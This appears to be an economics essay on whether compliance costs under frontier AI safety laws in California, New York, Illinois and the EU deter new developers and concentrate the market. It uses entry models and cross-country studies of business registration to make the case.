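# Do AI Safety Compliance Costs Deter Entry and Concentrate Frontier Development? Methods and Evidence

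## The claim, the rules it concerns and how entry is measured

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and only a handful of companies train them. Between 2024 and 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that require those companies to assess the dangers of their models, publish how they manage those dangers and report serious incidents. Critics argue that the money and staff time compliance takes keep new companies out and leave frontier AI to the companies already there. Economists have tested similar claims about rules on medicines, banks and data privacy, with mixed results that often depend on what they count as entry and what they compare it with.

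David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has made the current version of the claim. He objects to a draft federal bill that he says the AI developer Anthropic wrote. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps of training) as a frontier model. In an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A month later, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he added that the costs could fall on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage. Leading models now take roughly 10²⁷ FLOP to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

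### A chain of causes

The claim is that a rule imposes a cost on developers, that this cost deters some firms from entering, and that the market is therefore more concentrated than it would otherwise be. Each step needs its own evidence, because any one of them can be false while the others are true.

The safety compliance cost is what a developer spends or forgoes only because a rule requires it. *California SB 53* (2025) notes in its findings that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks, so a duty to publish one adds little for them. A newcomer without a framework would have more to do, if the law covered it.

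A rule can impose a real cost without deterring anyone. Training a frontier model requires chips, data centres and scarce staff even without regulation, and these make up the natural entry cost. The regulatory entry cost, which exists only because of a rule, deters entry only if it is large enough, relative to the natural entry cost, to change a firm's decision. If a firm could never have raised the money for the chips, the rule did not keep it out.

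Deterring entry does not necessarily increase concentration. The deterred firms might have stayed tiny or failed within a year. The rule might also burden incumbents more than other firms, which would reduce concentration. And the market may grow more concentrated for reasons unrelated to safety law, such as the rising price of a training run. So a critic cannot infer from a concentrated market that compliance costs deterred entry.

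### What the rules require, and of whom

The three state laws are similar. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of them, describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. SB 53, which served as the template, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

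New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definitions. As first signed, the act identified large developers by computing power. The 2026 amendment replaced this test with California's revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

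Illinois followed in July 2026. The Senate's text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats both thresholds. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it is the first of the three laws to require a yearly audit by an independent third party. California has no such requirement so far. Its newer statutes create a voluntary tier of state-approved auditors and a registry for people who audit AI, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, but they do not require developers to hire an auditor.

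The EU's AI Act instead has two levels, both defined mainly by training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines. A model that generates language, images or video normally counts as a general-purpose model if it was trained with more than about 10²³ FLOP. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and imposes much heavier duties on the provider, who may try to rebut the presumption. The EU therefore already uses the 10²⁵ threshold that Sacks objects to in the American bill.

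| Rule | Lighter duties | Heavier duties | Maximum fine | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP: a short transparency report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | Also above $500 million revenue: a published safety framework; summaries of risk assessments; regular reports on risks from internal use | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
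| New York RAISE Act | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours and no whistleblower section | As California, plus a disclosure filing every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois act | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours | As New York, but with a yearly filing and an independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
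| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Above about 10²³ FLOP: technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data | Above 10²⁵ FLOP: model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |

In all three state laws, the fines in the table apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP but earns less than $500 million must still publish its transparency report and report incidents, but the attorney general cannot seek these civil penalties if it fails to do so.

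Europe draws no such distinction. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, so it can take a larger share of a small firm's turnover. The maximum is €150 million, or 3 percent, for a provider with €5 billion in turnover, and €15 million, or 30 percent, for one with €50 million. The AI Office does not start with fines, however. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with providers as the "first tool of choice".

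### Duties that arrive with growth

Under the state laws, a start-up below the revenue line avoids the heavier duties when it enters and faces them only if its revenue grows past that line. If a new developer trains a frontier model in 2027 and first passes $500 million in annual revenue in 2028, it becomes a large developer at the start of 2029. In Illinois the audit duty begins 90 days after a developer first qualifies, as Wilson Sonsini confirm for the enacted law, so the company would have to retain an auditor from about the beginning of April 2029. It could then spread the audit's cost over roughly half a billion dollars in annual revenue.

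The critics could still be right, because founders and investors look ahead, and a cost that arrives only with success still lowers the value of succeeding. But the critics have to show that the cost is large enough to deter entry after years of discounting and after allowing for the good chance that the firm never reaches the threshold. A company might more naturally respond by holding its revenue below the threshold for a while, or by selling itself to an incumbent that already has a compliance department. Such sales could make the market more concentrated even if the rules deterred no firm from entering.

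Some entrants get no such relief. The revenue test includes affiliates, so an established technology company that sets up a new frontier laboratory is a large developer from its first training run, and so is a start-up that such a company controls.

In the EU, the heavier duties depend on the model, regardless of its maker's revenue. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the 10²⁵ threshold, which can be well before the first sale. The transition rules also favoured companies already in the market, because the European Commission gives models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply, while newer ones had to comply at once. That advantage was probably small, since models become outdated within months. Still, if compliance costs deter entry at all, they are more likely to do so under the European rules than under the American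 ones.

The American thresholds may change. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by January 2027. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) go much further, calling for baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training and deployment. These are not law, but if enacted without a size threshold, they would impose on start-ups from day one the duties that SB 53 postpones. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that drawing the line too broadly would needlessly regulate fairly benign models.

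### Entry, exit and concentration

Entry is the arrival of a new firm in a market, here usually a new developer of frontier models. Exit is the departure of an existing firm. Researchers need to count the two separately, because a market with six firms at the start and end of a period may have had no change or may have lost three firms and gained three.

Even counting entrants requires deciding when a firm has entered. It could be when the founders register the company, or when it starts its first large training run, releases a model or first earns revenue. A study that counts releases will miss a start-up that gave up halfway through training, which is the kind of firm the critics have in mind. As chips improve, more firms will cross the fixed compute line of 10²⁶ FLOP every year, so a count based on it will show a stream of entrants even if the same few companies stay far ahead of them.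 A count of firms within some distance of the best current model might show no new entrants.

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI): square each firm's market share in percent and add up the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Squaring gives the large firms most of the weight, with consequences that a made-up market shows:

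| Situation | Market shares (%) | Firms | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 4 | 3,000 |
| A newcomer wins 10%, evenly from all | 36, 27, 18, 9, 10 | 5 | 2,530 |
| A newcomer wins 1%, evenly from all | 39.6, 29.7, 19.8, 9.9, 1 | 5 | 2,941 |
| A newcomer arrives while the leader pulls ahead | 50, 25, 15, 5, 5 | 5 | 3,400 |

A rule that kept out the 1 percent firm would have done real harm to that firm but hardly changed the concentration index. In the last row, entry and concentration rise together. A finding about entry therefore can't be used as a finding about concentration, or vice versa.

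### Which market

All these numbers depend on how the market is defined, and people debating AI rules often conflate three businesses that have little in common. The first is training frontier models, which the heavier duties target. The second is releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The third, which has by far the most start-ups, is building applications on a model that someone else trained.

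The European Commission exempts open-weight developers from most of the paperwork if the licence is truly free and the model falls below the systemic-risk level, though not from the copyright policy or the training-data summary. The state laws make no exception for open weights. SB 53 counts offering a model to others for "use, modification, copying" as deployment.

Application builders mostly fall outside these rules because they don't train models on that scale. Companies that adapt an existing model are also unlikely to be covered. In the EU, a firm that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which means over 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. SB 53 refers to the computing power that "the person has used". The most natural reading also excludes a company that lightly adapts another's model, although the wording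 on fine-tuning leaves some room for dispute.

Applications face their own rules. The AI Act's provisions on high-risk systems, meaning those in sensitive uses such as hiring, will apply to many small firms. The recent EU delays concern these provisions, which will now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). A survey of application start-ups worried about the high-risk rules would provide no evidence about who trains frontier models.

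### What would have happened otherwise

The claim is that fewer firms exist than would have existed without the rule. Nobody can observe how many would have existed, which economists call the counterfactual, and nearly every dispute about the evidence is about how to estimate it. Comparing the market before and after a law does not isolate the law's effect, because chip prices, investors' enthusiasm and the technology all changed in the same months.

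A common remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group subject to the rule with the change in a similar group not subject to it. For example, suppose ten start-ups a year enter an industry in one state before a new rule and seven after it, while in a second state without the rule the number falls from eight to seven. A before-and-after comparison in the first state would attribute the loss of three start-ups a year to the rule. Comparing the two states afterwards, at seven each, would show no effect. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second state's fall of one from the first state's fall of three and attributes the remaining loss of two start-ups a year to the rule.

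That answer depends on the assumption that entry would have followed parallel trends in the two states if neither had passed a rule. It also assumes that the first state's rule doesn't affect the second state. If deterred founders move across the border, they inflate the comparison group and make the estimate too large. The estimate will be too small if firms across the border also comply, because their losses hide part of the effect.

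Both conditions are hard to meet in frontier AI. New York's act applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, so it covers a Texas developer with customers in Manhattan. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center likewise expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they are. There may be no unaffected group of American frontier developers. There are also so few developers that one firm's failure for reasons unrelated to a law could outweigh any effect of that law.

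It is even uncertain when the "before" period ends. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed it that December and signed the amendment in March 2026. The act takes effect in January 2027. It could have deterred a founder at any of those points, and for the first nine months the prospective penalties were ten times what they are now.

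## Theory: how a compliance cost changes the number of firms

We can't observe how many firms would have existed without a rule, so it helps to have a model that predicts the number. Economists usually start with Cournot's model, in which N identical firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to produce, taking the others' output as given.

Suppose the market price is P = a − bQ. Q is the total output, a is the price at which nobody buys, and b is how much the price drops with each extra unit. Every unit costs c to make. If a firm that makes q units adds one more, it gains the margin on that unit, a − bQ − c, but it also lowers the price of the units it was already selling, which costs it bq. It expands until the gain equals the loss. All firms are alike, so Q = Nq, and the condition becomes

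a − c = b(N + 1)q

Each firm therefore makes (a − c) / (b(N + 1)) units and earns a margin of (a − c) / (N + 1) on each. Multiplying the two gives its profit before fixed costs:

profit per firm = (a − c)² / (b(N + 1)²)

Profit per firm falls quickly as firms enter. *Raising Rivals’ Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) explains that more firms share the total profit, and the total shrinks because they compete harder.

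Now let anyone enter by paying a fixed cost F. Firms keep arriving as long as the profit exceeds F, and entry stops when

N + 1 = (a − c) / √(bF)

The entry cost is F = K + R, where K is the natural entry cost and R is the regulatory entry cost. Because F is under a square root in the denominator, N is a convex function of F, so each further dollar of entry cost removes fewer firms than the one before. The same compliance cost therefore removes far fewer firms from an industry that was already expensive to enter. The table shows the effect of adding a $10 million compliance cost to three made-up industries with the same demand but different natural entry costs.

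| Natural entry cost K | Firms without the rule | Firms with R = $10 million | Firms lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 59 | 41.4 | 17.6 |
| $100 million | 18.0 | 17.1 | 0.9 |
| $1 billion | 5 | 4.97 | 0.03 |

Fisman and Sarria-Allende (2004) based their study of manufacturing, *Regulation of Entry and the Distortion of Industrial Organization*, on this argument. They give oil refining and tobacco as examples of industries where a modest entry rule should hardly matter.

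Like oil refining, frontier AI has high fixed costs. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that developers pay a very large fixed cost to train a model and comparatively little to run it. It cites an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year for fifteen years.

### A small cost and a large one

In a market with five firms, N + 1 = 6. If R is 1.34 percent of K, a ratio from one estimate of what AI safety rules cost, N + 1 falls to 6 / √1.0134, or about 5.96. If R is as large as K, N + 1 falls to 6 / √2, or about 4.24. For small costs, the percentage fall in N + 1 is about half the percentage rise in F.

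A rise in the natural entry cost can have the same effect on a much larger scale. If K triples in a year and the market does not grow, N + 1 falls from 6 to about 3.46, so the market can support only two firms.

A market can't contain 4.96 firms, so the effect of a rise in the fixed cost F depends on how close the last firm is to breaking even. Suppose that with five firms in the market, each earns $1 billion before fixed costs. A sixth firm would reduce this to 36/49 of a billion each, or about $735 million. The market therefore has exactly five firms when F is more than $735 million and no more than $1 billion. If F is $1 billion, the fifth firm only just breaks even, and any rise will push it out. If F is just over $735 million, it would have to rise by about 36 percent to do so.

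A 1.34 percent rise in F therefore usually removes no firm. If F is equally likely to lie anywhere between the two limits, the fifth firm exits about one time in twenty. When it does, the HHI rises from 2,000 to 2,500 and every remaining firm's margin rises by a fifth. Doubling F reduces the number of firms from five to three, wherever F started within the range.

How close the weakest firm is to breaking even therefore matters as much as the size of the compliance cost. Outsiders rarely know how close that is, and a developer that is losing money while it waits for a breakthrough may not know either.

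### What the model omits

The economic model's largest omission is probably delay. A rule that delays a release costs the developer sales, and for a product that becomes outdated within months, those sales may be worth far more than the paperwork. If an AI model would have sold for eighteen months and the developer loses the first three, its profit falls by about a sixth. That affects the number of firms as much as a 20 percent rise in F would, about fifteen times the effect of the 1.34 percent. The economic model therefore understates the harm. But if every developer waits equally long, each AI model's successor also arrives later, so the selling period mostly shifts rather than shrinks. The harm is greatest when newcomers wait longer than incumbents. The transparency reports required by the state laws are a much lighter demand than a wait for a regulator's approval.

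Uncertainty also discourages entry. An entrant in Cournot's model knows F before it pays, whereas a real founder has to guess what the rules will be in three years. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of models in which firms enter and leave over time, lists uncertainty about future demand and costs as important to both decisions. A founder who can't get the money back has a reason to wait until the rules are clearer, even if the expected compliance cost is modest, but waiting means falling behind competitors. A settled law might therefore encourage more entry than years of argument over a possible one.

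The survey also defines the sunk entry cost as the cost of entering minus whatever the firm recovers when it leaves. Compliance therefore matters more than its share of the budget suggests, because a failed laboratory can sell or rent out its chips but cannot sell its safety framework. If the laboratory can recover half of K and none of R, a compliance cost equal to 1.34 percent of K is 2.68 percent of the natural cost that is sunk.

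Sunk costs can deter entry, but they also give firms already in the market less reason to leave. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries*, a study of 31 chemical products, found more producers where sunk costs were high relative to variable costs, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. This result fits barriers to exit better than deterrence of entry. By the same logic, a one-off compliance cost can keep out new firms but won't drive out a firm that has already paid it, while the recurring cost of a yearly audit can keep out new firms and drive out existing ones.

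The Cournot model assumes that any firm expecting to earn more than F can raise the money to enter. But a start-up with a fixed budget may have to pay for compliance by buying less computing power, which makes its AI model worse and lowers its expected profit by more than R. The Cournot model therefore understates the effect on such firms. This is probably less of a concern for a company that has raised a billion dollars, since investors who will pay for the chips will seldom refuse another 1.34 percent for compliance.

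Two more omissions concern how compliance costs vary between firms and over time. If testing a more capable model costs more, R rises along with K, and expensive training no longer dilutes the burden. The convexity argument is reassuring only if R stays roughly the same while K grows. Experience also matters. Sheldon (2008), writing about genetically modified crops in *The Biotechnology Sector*, expects firms that know the approval process to win a larger share of approvals at first. He argues that this advantage fades as others learn, but that the cost of approval continues to limit the number of developers.

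Exemptions work in the other direction, at least for entry. A start-up below California's $500 million revenue line faces an F that is close to K, so the model overstates how much the heavier duties deter it. The duties instead act as a tax on growth. Suppose they cost $5 million a year and the company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue. It would then make more profit by stopping at $500 million than by earning anything between $500 million and $525 million. If many companies were in this position, economists would expect bunching, an unusually large number of firms just below the line. A frontier developer whose revenue doubles every year would probably skip this range from one calendar year to the next.

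Finally, Cournot's model assumes fairly mild competition. Korinek and Vipra reported in 2024 that the leading laboratories' prices barely covered their variable costs, which is closer to Bertrand's model, where firms undercut one another until price equals marginal cost. With identical products and any fixed cost, only one firm can survive in that model. Yet by Korinek and Vipra's count, 16 laboratories had by then surpassed the original GPT-4. They attribute this to entrants investing for much larger rewards later. If so, a founder's decision to enter depends mainly on beliefs about a distant and possibly enormous market, and a compliance cost paid today influences it less.

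### Spending that grows with the market

In the models so far, a growing market makes room for more firms. Sheldon gives a simple version in which N = √(S/F), where S is the total amount customers spend, so a market four times as large holds twice as many firms. Some industries stay concentrated however much they grow. The economist John Sutton offered an explanation after studying twenty food and drink markets in six countries.

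Suppose firms can spend money to improve their products, for example through research. A better product brings in more revenue in a larger market, so each firm has more reason to outspend its rivals, who have to follow or lose customers. The cost of competing therefore rises with market size and uses up the profits that would otherwise have supported newcomers. Economists call this spending an endogenous sunk cost because competition determines its size.

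In the version that Sheldon sets out, the cost of quality rises with a power of quality, γ. A higher γ means that returns to research diminish faster. Once the market is large, the number of firms settles where

N + 1/N − 2 = γ/2

With γ = 6.4, for instance, N is 5. Market size does not appear in the equation, so if customers spend four times as much, there are still five firms, and each sinks four times as much into its product.

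The initial setup cost, which would include a one-off compliance cost, also drops out of the equation. It matters only as a share of a firm's total sunk cost, including the escalated research. A compliance cost equal to 1.34 percent of that total reduces the number of firms by about 0.04, much as in Cournot's model. But if the total triples every year while the compliance cost stays the same, both the share and the effect fall by two thirds every year.

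American supermarkets seem to work this way. *Does Sutton apply to supermarkets?* (Ellickson 2007) found that four to six firms take most of the sales in a market regardless of its size. Larger markets have more firms, but the additional ones are a fringe of low-quality stores.

Whether escalation keeps an industry concentrated also depends on whether one product can take customers from the others. Sheldon explains that many firms can coexist despite heavy research spending if each works on a separate technology for separate customers. General-purpose AI models are unlikely to divide the market this way. The same model can edit text, check code and plan a holiday, so a developer that improves its model threatens rivals in all of those uses.

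The theory therefore predicts a concentrated frontier even without safety rules, but it doesn't predict that the same firms will always lead. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in March 2023, had a model among the top three within 17 months, and Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the market was open to anyone able to spend enough. xAI is only one case, though, and few founders have Musk's access to money.

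### When a firm gains from a cost

Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a firm can profit from a cost it pays itself if the cost burdens its competitors more. Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. The fringe firms take the price as given and produce until their marginal cost equals it. The dominant firm serves the remaining customers and sets its price based on their demand.

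When a rule raises the fringe's marginal costs, the fringe produces less, and the dominant firm can charge more for the same output. The dominant firm gains if this price increase is larger than the increase in its own average cost. In one example, the dominant firm has half the market, and a 1 percent price rise reduces total demand by 0.5 percent and increases the fringe's supply by 1 percent. If the rule adds $10 to the fringe's marginal cost, the dominant firm can raise its price by $5 without selling any less. It gains as long as the rule adds less than $5 to its own average cost.

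A dominant firm can gain from raising its rivals' costs even if no rival leaves the market, and it doesn't have to sell at a loss first, as it would in a price war. Salop and Scheffman mention mandatory product standards as a case where the cost to the dominant firm may be almost nothing. An AI developer that already publishes a safety framework might also face almost no added cost when a law requires one.

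But their fringe reacts to marginal costs, and much of the cost of AI compliance is fixed. Hviid and Olczak extended the idea to fixed costs and reached the stronger result that a firm can gain even when the rule costs it as much as it costs its rivals, provided that one of them leaves. In the five-firm market above, suppose F is $900 million, so each firm keeps $100 million of its $1 billion. If a rule raises F to just over $1 billion, one firm leaves, and the other four each earn $1.44 billion and keep almost $440 million, more than four times as much as before.

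By the same arithmetic, a rule that adds only $12 million to F drives no firm out and costs each one $12 million. An incumbent that wants to exclude rivals through an equal fixed cost needs a rule expensive enough to drive out at least one firm, and it has to be sure that it won't be that firm. A mild rule makes sense as an exclusionary strategy only if some rival is close to exiting or the incumbent's own extra cost is near zero. Even then, a profit from the rule would not prove that the incumbent had shaped it.

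### When a rule enlarges demand

A safety rule may also make customers more willing to buy. A hospital or bank that can't judge whether a model is safe may avoid AI, or buy only from a well-known supplier. If an independent body has approved the model, the customer can rely less on the supplier's reputation. This would help an unknown entrant more than a well-known incumbent.

In Cournot's model, a small increase in demand offsets a small compliance cost. If approval brings in 1.34 percent more customers at every price, it cancels a 1.34 percent rise in F, and the number of firms stays the same. If R is as large as K, demand has to double to offset it.

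Part of the mechanism has some theoretical support. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on an AI model bear costs when it is unsafe, so a developer can charge them more for access to a safer one. But the paper also warns that audits and fines reduce the profits from adopting AI and might slow adoption, which would shrink demand. Neither result establishes that official approval creates trust, which depends on whether buyers believe the approval is meaningful. A law that only requires a company to publish documents doesn't involve any approval.

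A start-up exempt from the Illinois audit duty saves the fee but has no audit to show its customers. It could pay for one voluntarily, and California's planned tier of state-approved auditors might make such an audit more convincing.

Disclosure can also help entrants by making it easier for customers to switch. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model this in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. An incumbent publishes information and tools that help a business adapt the incumbent's model, and some of these also help the business adapt a rival's model later. Requiring full openness makes the entrant more attractive, but it can also lead the incumbent to stop trying to keep the customer and raise its fee while it still can, so businesses adapt AI less in the meantime. Full openness goes far beyond a safety framework or an incident report, so any such effect of the present laws is likely to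 be weak.

### Predictions that data can test

These mechanisms leave different traces, and a study that looks at several of them can do more than one that only counts firms.

| Mechanism | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| A fixed compliance cost deters entry | The same cost removes more firms where natural entry costs are low. The remaining firms earn higher margins. When demand grows, existing firms expand and few new ones appear. |
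| Rivals escalate their spending | Concentration is high before the rule and in places without it. As the market grows, spending per firm rises and the number of leading firms hardly changes. |
| A rule raises rivals' costs | Prices rise. The dominant firm's profit rises, while the profits of smaller firms usually fall. |
| Approval builds trust | Customers buy more at the same price, and little-known firms gain most. |
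| An exemption taxes growth | Entry hardly changes. Firms bunch below the threshold, and more of them sell themselves to larger companies. |

Fisman and Sarria-Allende, who found the pattern in the first row across manufacturing industries, looked at margins because the number of firms can fall without any change in competition. For example, a rule might lead owners to combine several businesses into one legal entity to save on paperwork. Higher margins suggest that competition has actually decreased.

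Deterred entry and raised rivals' costs both increase margins, so margins can't distinguish between them. Telling them apart requires the profits of individual firms, which private AI developers seldom publish. The number of frontier developers is also a weak measure. In a five-firm market with a compliance cost of 1.34 percent of K, the model predicts no change in that number about 95 percent of the time, so a steady count after a new law is consistent with either a small cost or none. The effect of a fixed cost should be easiest to detect among developers of smaller models, because they face lower natural entry costs and there are more of them.

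## Comparisons across countries and industries

Economists have often used the cost of registering a business to test whether regulation keeps firms out. Almost every company in the world pays this cost, and registration takes two days in some countries and months in others. Many of the affected industries are also cheap to enter, so a fixed cost should have a visible effect on entry.

### Counting procedures in 85 countries

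In *The Regulation of Entry*, Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2002) recorded what 85 countries required of a new company in 1999. To make the countries comparable, they assumed the same firm in each: a domestically owned limited company in the largest city, with 5 to 50 employees and rented premises. They counted a step as a procedure only if the law required it and the founder had to deal with an outsider, such as a ministry, a notary or an auditor. They used the official number of business days for each step and assumed that founders do several steps at once where they can. The cost includes fees, forms, stamps and legal charges, but not bribes.

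| Country | Procedures | Business days | Cost (% of GDP per person) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| United States | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Germany | 10 | 42 | 15.7 |
| France | 15 | 53 | 14.3 |
| Italy | 16 | 62 | 20.0 |
| Mozambique | 19 | 149 | 111.5 |
| Dominican Republic | 21 | 80 | 463.1 |
| Average of all 85 | 10.5 | 47 | 47 |

These figures assume that a founder completes every official procedure in person. In Georgia, that took 13 procedures, 69 business days and $375 in fees. Founders who could afford it could instead pay a legal advisory firm $610 and have a company in three days, so the barrier for them was in effect a few hundred dollars.

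Very little of this regulation concerns safety. Of the 10.5 procedures in the average country, about 0.3 dealt with health and safety and 0.1 with the environment. The richest quarter of countries had no health and safety procedures. Djankov and colleagues also assumed that their imaginary firm was exempt from industry-specific rules. Most of what they measured is paperwork, such as checking that the company's name is unique, notarising its deeds and opening its bank account.

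Djankov and colleagues found that countries requiring more procedures to start a business had more corruption, even after allowing for income. Ten fewer procedures were associated with an improvement in the corruption score about as large as the gap between Italy and France. Heavier regulation was not associated with better products, less pollution or fewer deaths from accidental poisoning. They concluded that the main beneficiaries were the politicians and officials who could charge founders for help getting through the process.

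That may be right, but it isn't evidence about entry, because the study didn't count new firms. A country with many procedures and many bribes could still have many start-ups, since founders can bribe their way around the procedures. It is also unclear what causes what. Corrupt officials may invent procedures so they can sell exemptions, or weak courts may lead to both corruption and heavy paperwork. Djankov and colleagues warn that unobserved differences between countries could account for their results.

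Their closest measure of market structure was a survey that asked whether local competition was intense. Respondents in countries with more procedures reported less competition, but the link shrank by about two thirds and lost statistical significance once they controlled for income. If entry rules protected incumbents, listed companies would be expected to earn higher profits where the rules were heavier. They found no sign of this, though they call their profit data very crude.

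### Comparing industries within a country

Klapper, Laeven and Rajan (2004), in *Entry Regulation as a Barrier to Entrepreneurship*, used the accounts of about 3.4 million limited-liability companies in 21 European countries. They measured entry as the share of companies that were one or two years old in 1998 and 1999. The share was only 3.8 percent in Italy, which is famous for its small businesses, compared with an average of 13.5 percent for France, Germany and the United Kingdom.

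Registration cost about twice as much in Italy as the average for those three countries, relative to income. But France required 15 procedures to Italy's 16, and Germany's fees weren't far below Italy's. Italy also has different taxes, courts and banks, any of which could discourage founders, and comparing whole countries can't separate their effects from those of registration rules.

Klapper and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales had introduced in 1998 to study finance. Rajan and Zingales had asked whether industries that depend on outside money grow faster in countries with well-developed financial systems. Klapper and colleagues asked whether costly registration reduces entry most in the industries that new firms would naturally enter most often. In simplified form, they estimated

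entry rate = industry effect + country effect + φ × (natural entry rate × registration cost)

The industry effect accounts for whatever makes retail easier to enter than papermaking in every country, and the country effect for whatever makes all industries harder to enter in Italy than in Britain. The coefficient φ then depends only on whether the gap in entry rates between high-entry and low-entry industries is narrower in countries where registration is expensive. The study uses each industry's entry rate in the United States, where registration costs almost nothing, as its natural entry rate.

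Some made-up entry rates show both the strength and the weakness of this approach:

| Industry | Country with cheap registration | Country with costly registration | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 15% | 9% | 6 points |
| Paper | 8% | 4% | 4 points |
| Retail minus paper | 7 points | 5 points | 2 points |

Entry is 6 points lower in the second country in retail and 4 points lower in paper, so the method gives an estimate of 2 points. Suppose a recession there had caused 3 points of the gap in each industry, and registration only the remaining 3 in retail and 1 in paper. The estimate would still be 2, so the recession doesn't bias it. But the estimate would also be 2 if there had been no recession and registration had caused the whole gap in both industries. The method removes any effect that is the same in all industries, even if registration caused it.

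Klapper and colleagues say that they can estimate only relative effects, not the total. Their example compares retail with the pulp and paper industry. The gap in entry rates between the two industries averaged 5 percentage points across countries. It was half a point wider in the Czech Republic, where registration cost 8 percent of income per person, than in Italy, where it cost 20 percent. The country effect absorbs the difference of almost 10 points between Italy and its three neighbours, so that difference has almost no influence on the estimate, and we can't tell from this study how much of it the registration rules caused.

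The relative effect looks causal. It was about as large when Klapper and colleagues kept only each country's smallest industries, which probably had too little political influence to have shaped the rules. It was strongest in rich countries and those with little corruption, where officials are more likely to enforce the law. It also held when they replaced each country's actual registration cost with one predicted from the historical origin of its legal system.

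The weakest assumption is that American entry rates measure how easy an industry is to enter. Klapper and colleagues admit to "a degree of heroism" in making it. They used rates from 1998 and 1999, the height of the internet boom, which had a correlation of only 0.32 with the average for 1990 to 2000. The result held when they used the longer average, and also when they used British entry rates.

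The study also found that where registration was expensive, new companies in high-entry industries started out larger, as they should if entry has a fixed cost. Productivity in those industries grew more slowly among companies more than five years old, but not among younger ones. This fits the critics' broader complaint that protected incumbents become less efficient.

Klapper and colleagues measure entry by incorporation, so a baker who trades as a sole proprietor for five years and then forms a company counts as a new firm only in the sixth year. They recognise that high costs may lead some owners to put off incorporating until they can afford it. In that case, the rule delays incorporation but may hardly change the number of bakeries.

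### Industries that are expensive to enter

Fisman and Sarria-Allende used the same method to study the number of firms in an industry, which bears more directly on concentration. They expected a small entry cost to matter less where entry is already expensive, and found that it did. In Peru, where registration was fairly expensive, the gap in the number of firms between industrial machinery (high firm turnover) and paper (low turnover) was 11 percent narrower than in Singapore, where registration was fairly cheap. The gap in average firm size was about 5 percent narrower.

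Entry rules did not change each industry's share of a country's manufacturing, but fewer and larger firms produced that output. Fisman and Sarria-Allende repeated the analysis with an index of labour regulation in place of registration costs and found no significant effects. Rules that mainly raise the cost of employing people apparently did not distort the number of firms in the same way. A yearly safety audit may have more in common with those rules than with a registration fee, because a firm keeps paying for it while it operates.

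They conclude that entry regulation has little effect on the number of firms where natural barriers are high. Their estimates support the weaker claim that the effect is smaller in the paper industry than in machinery. They don't show that the effect in paper is close to zero, because country effects absorb any influence that regulation has on all industries alike.

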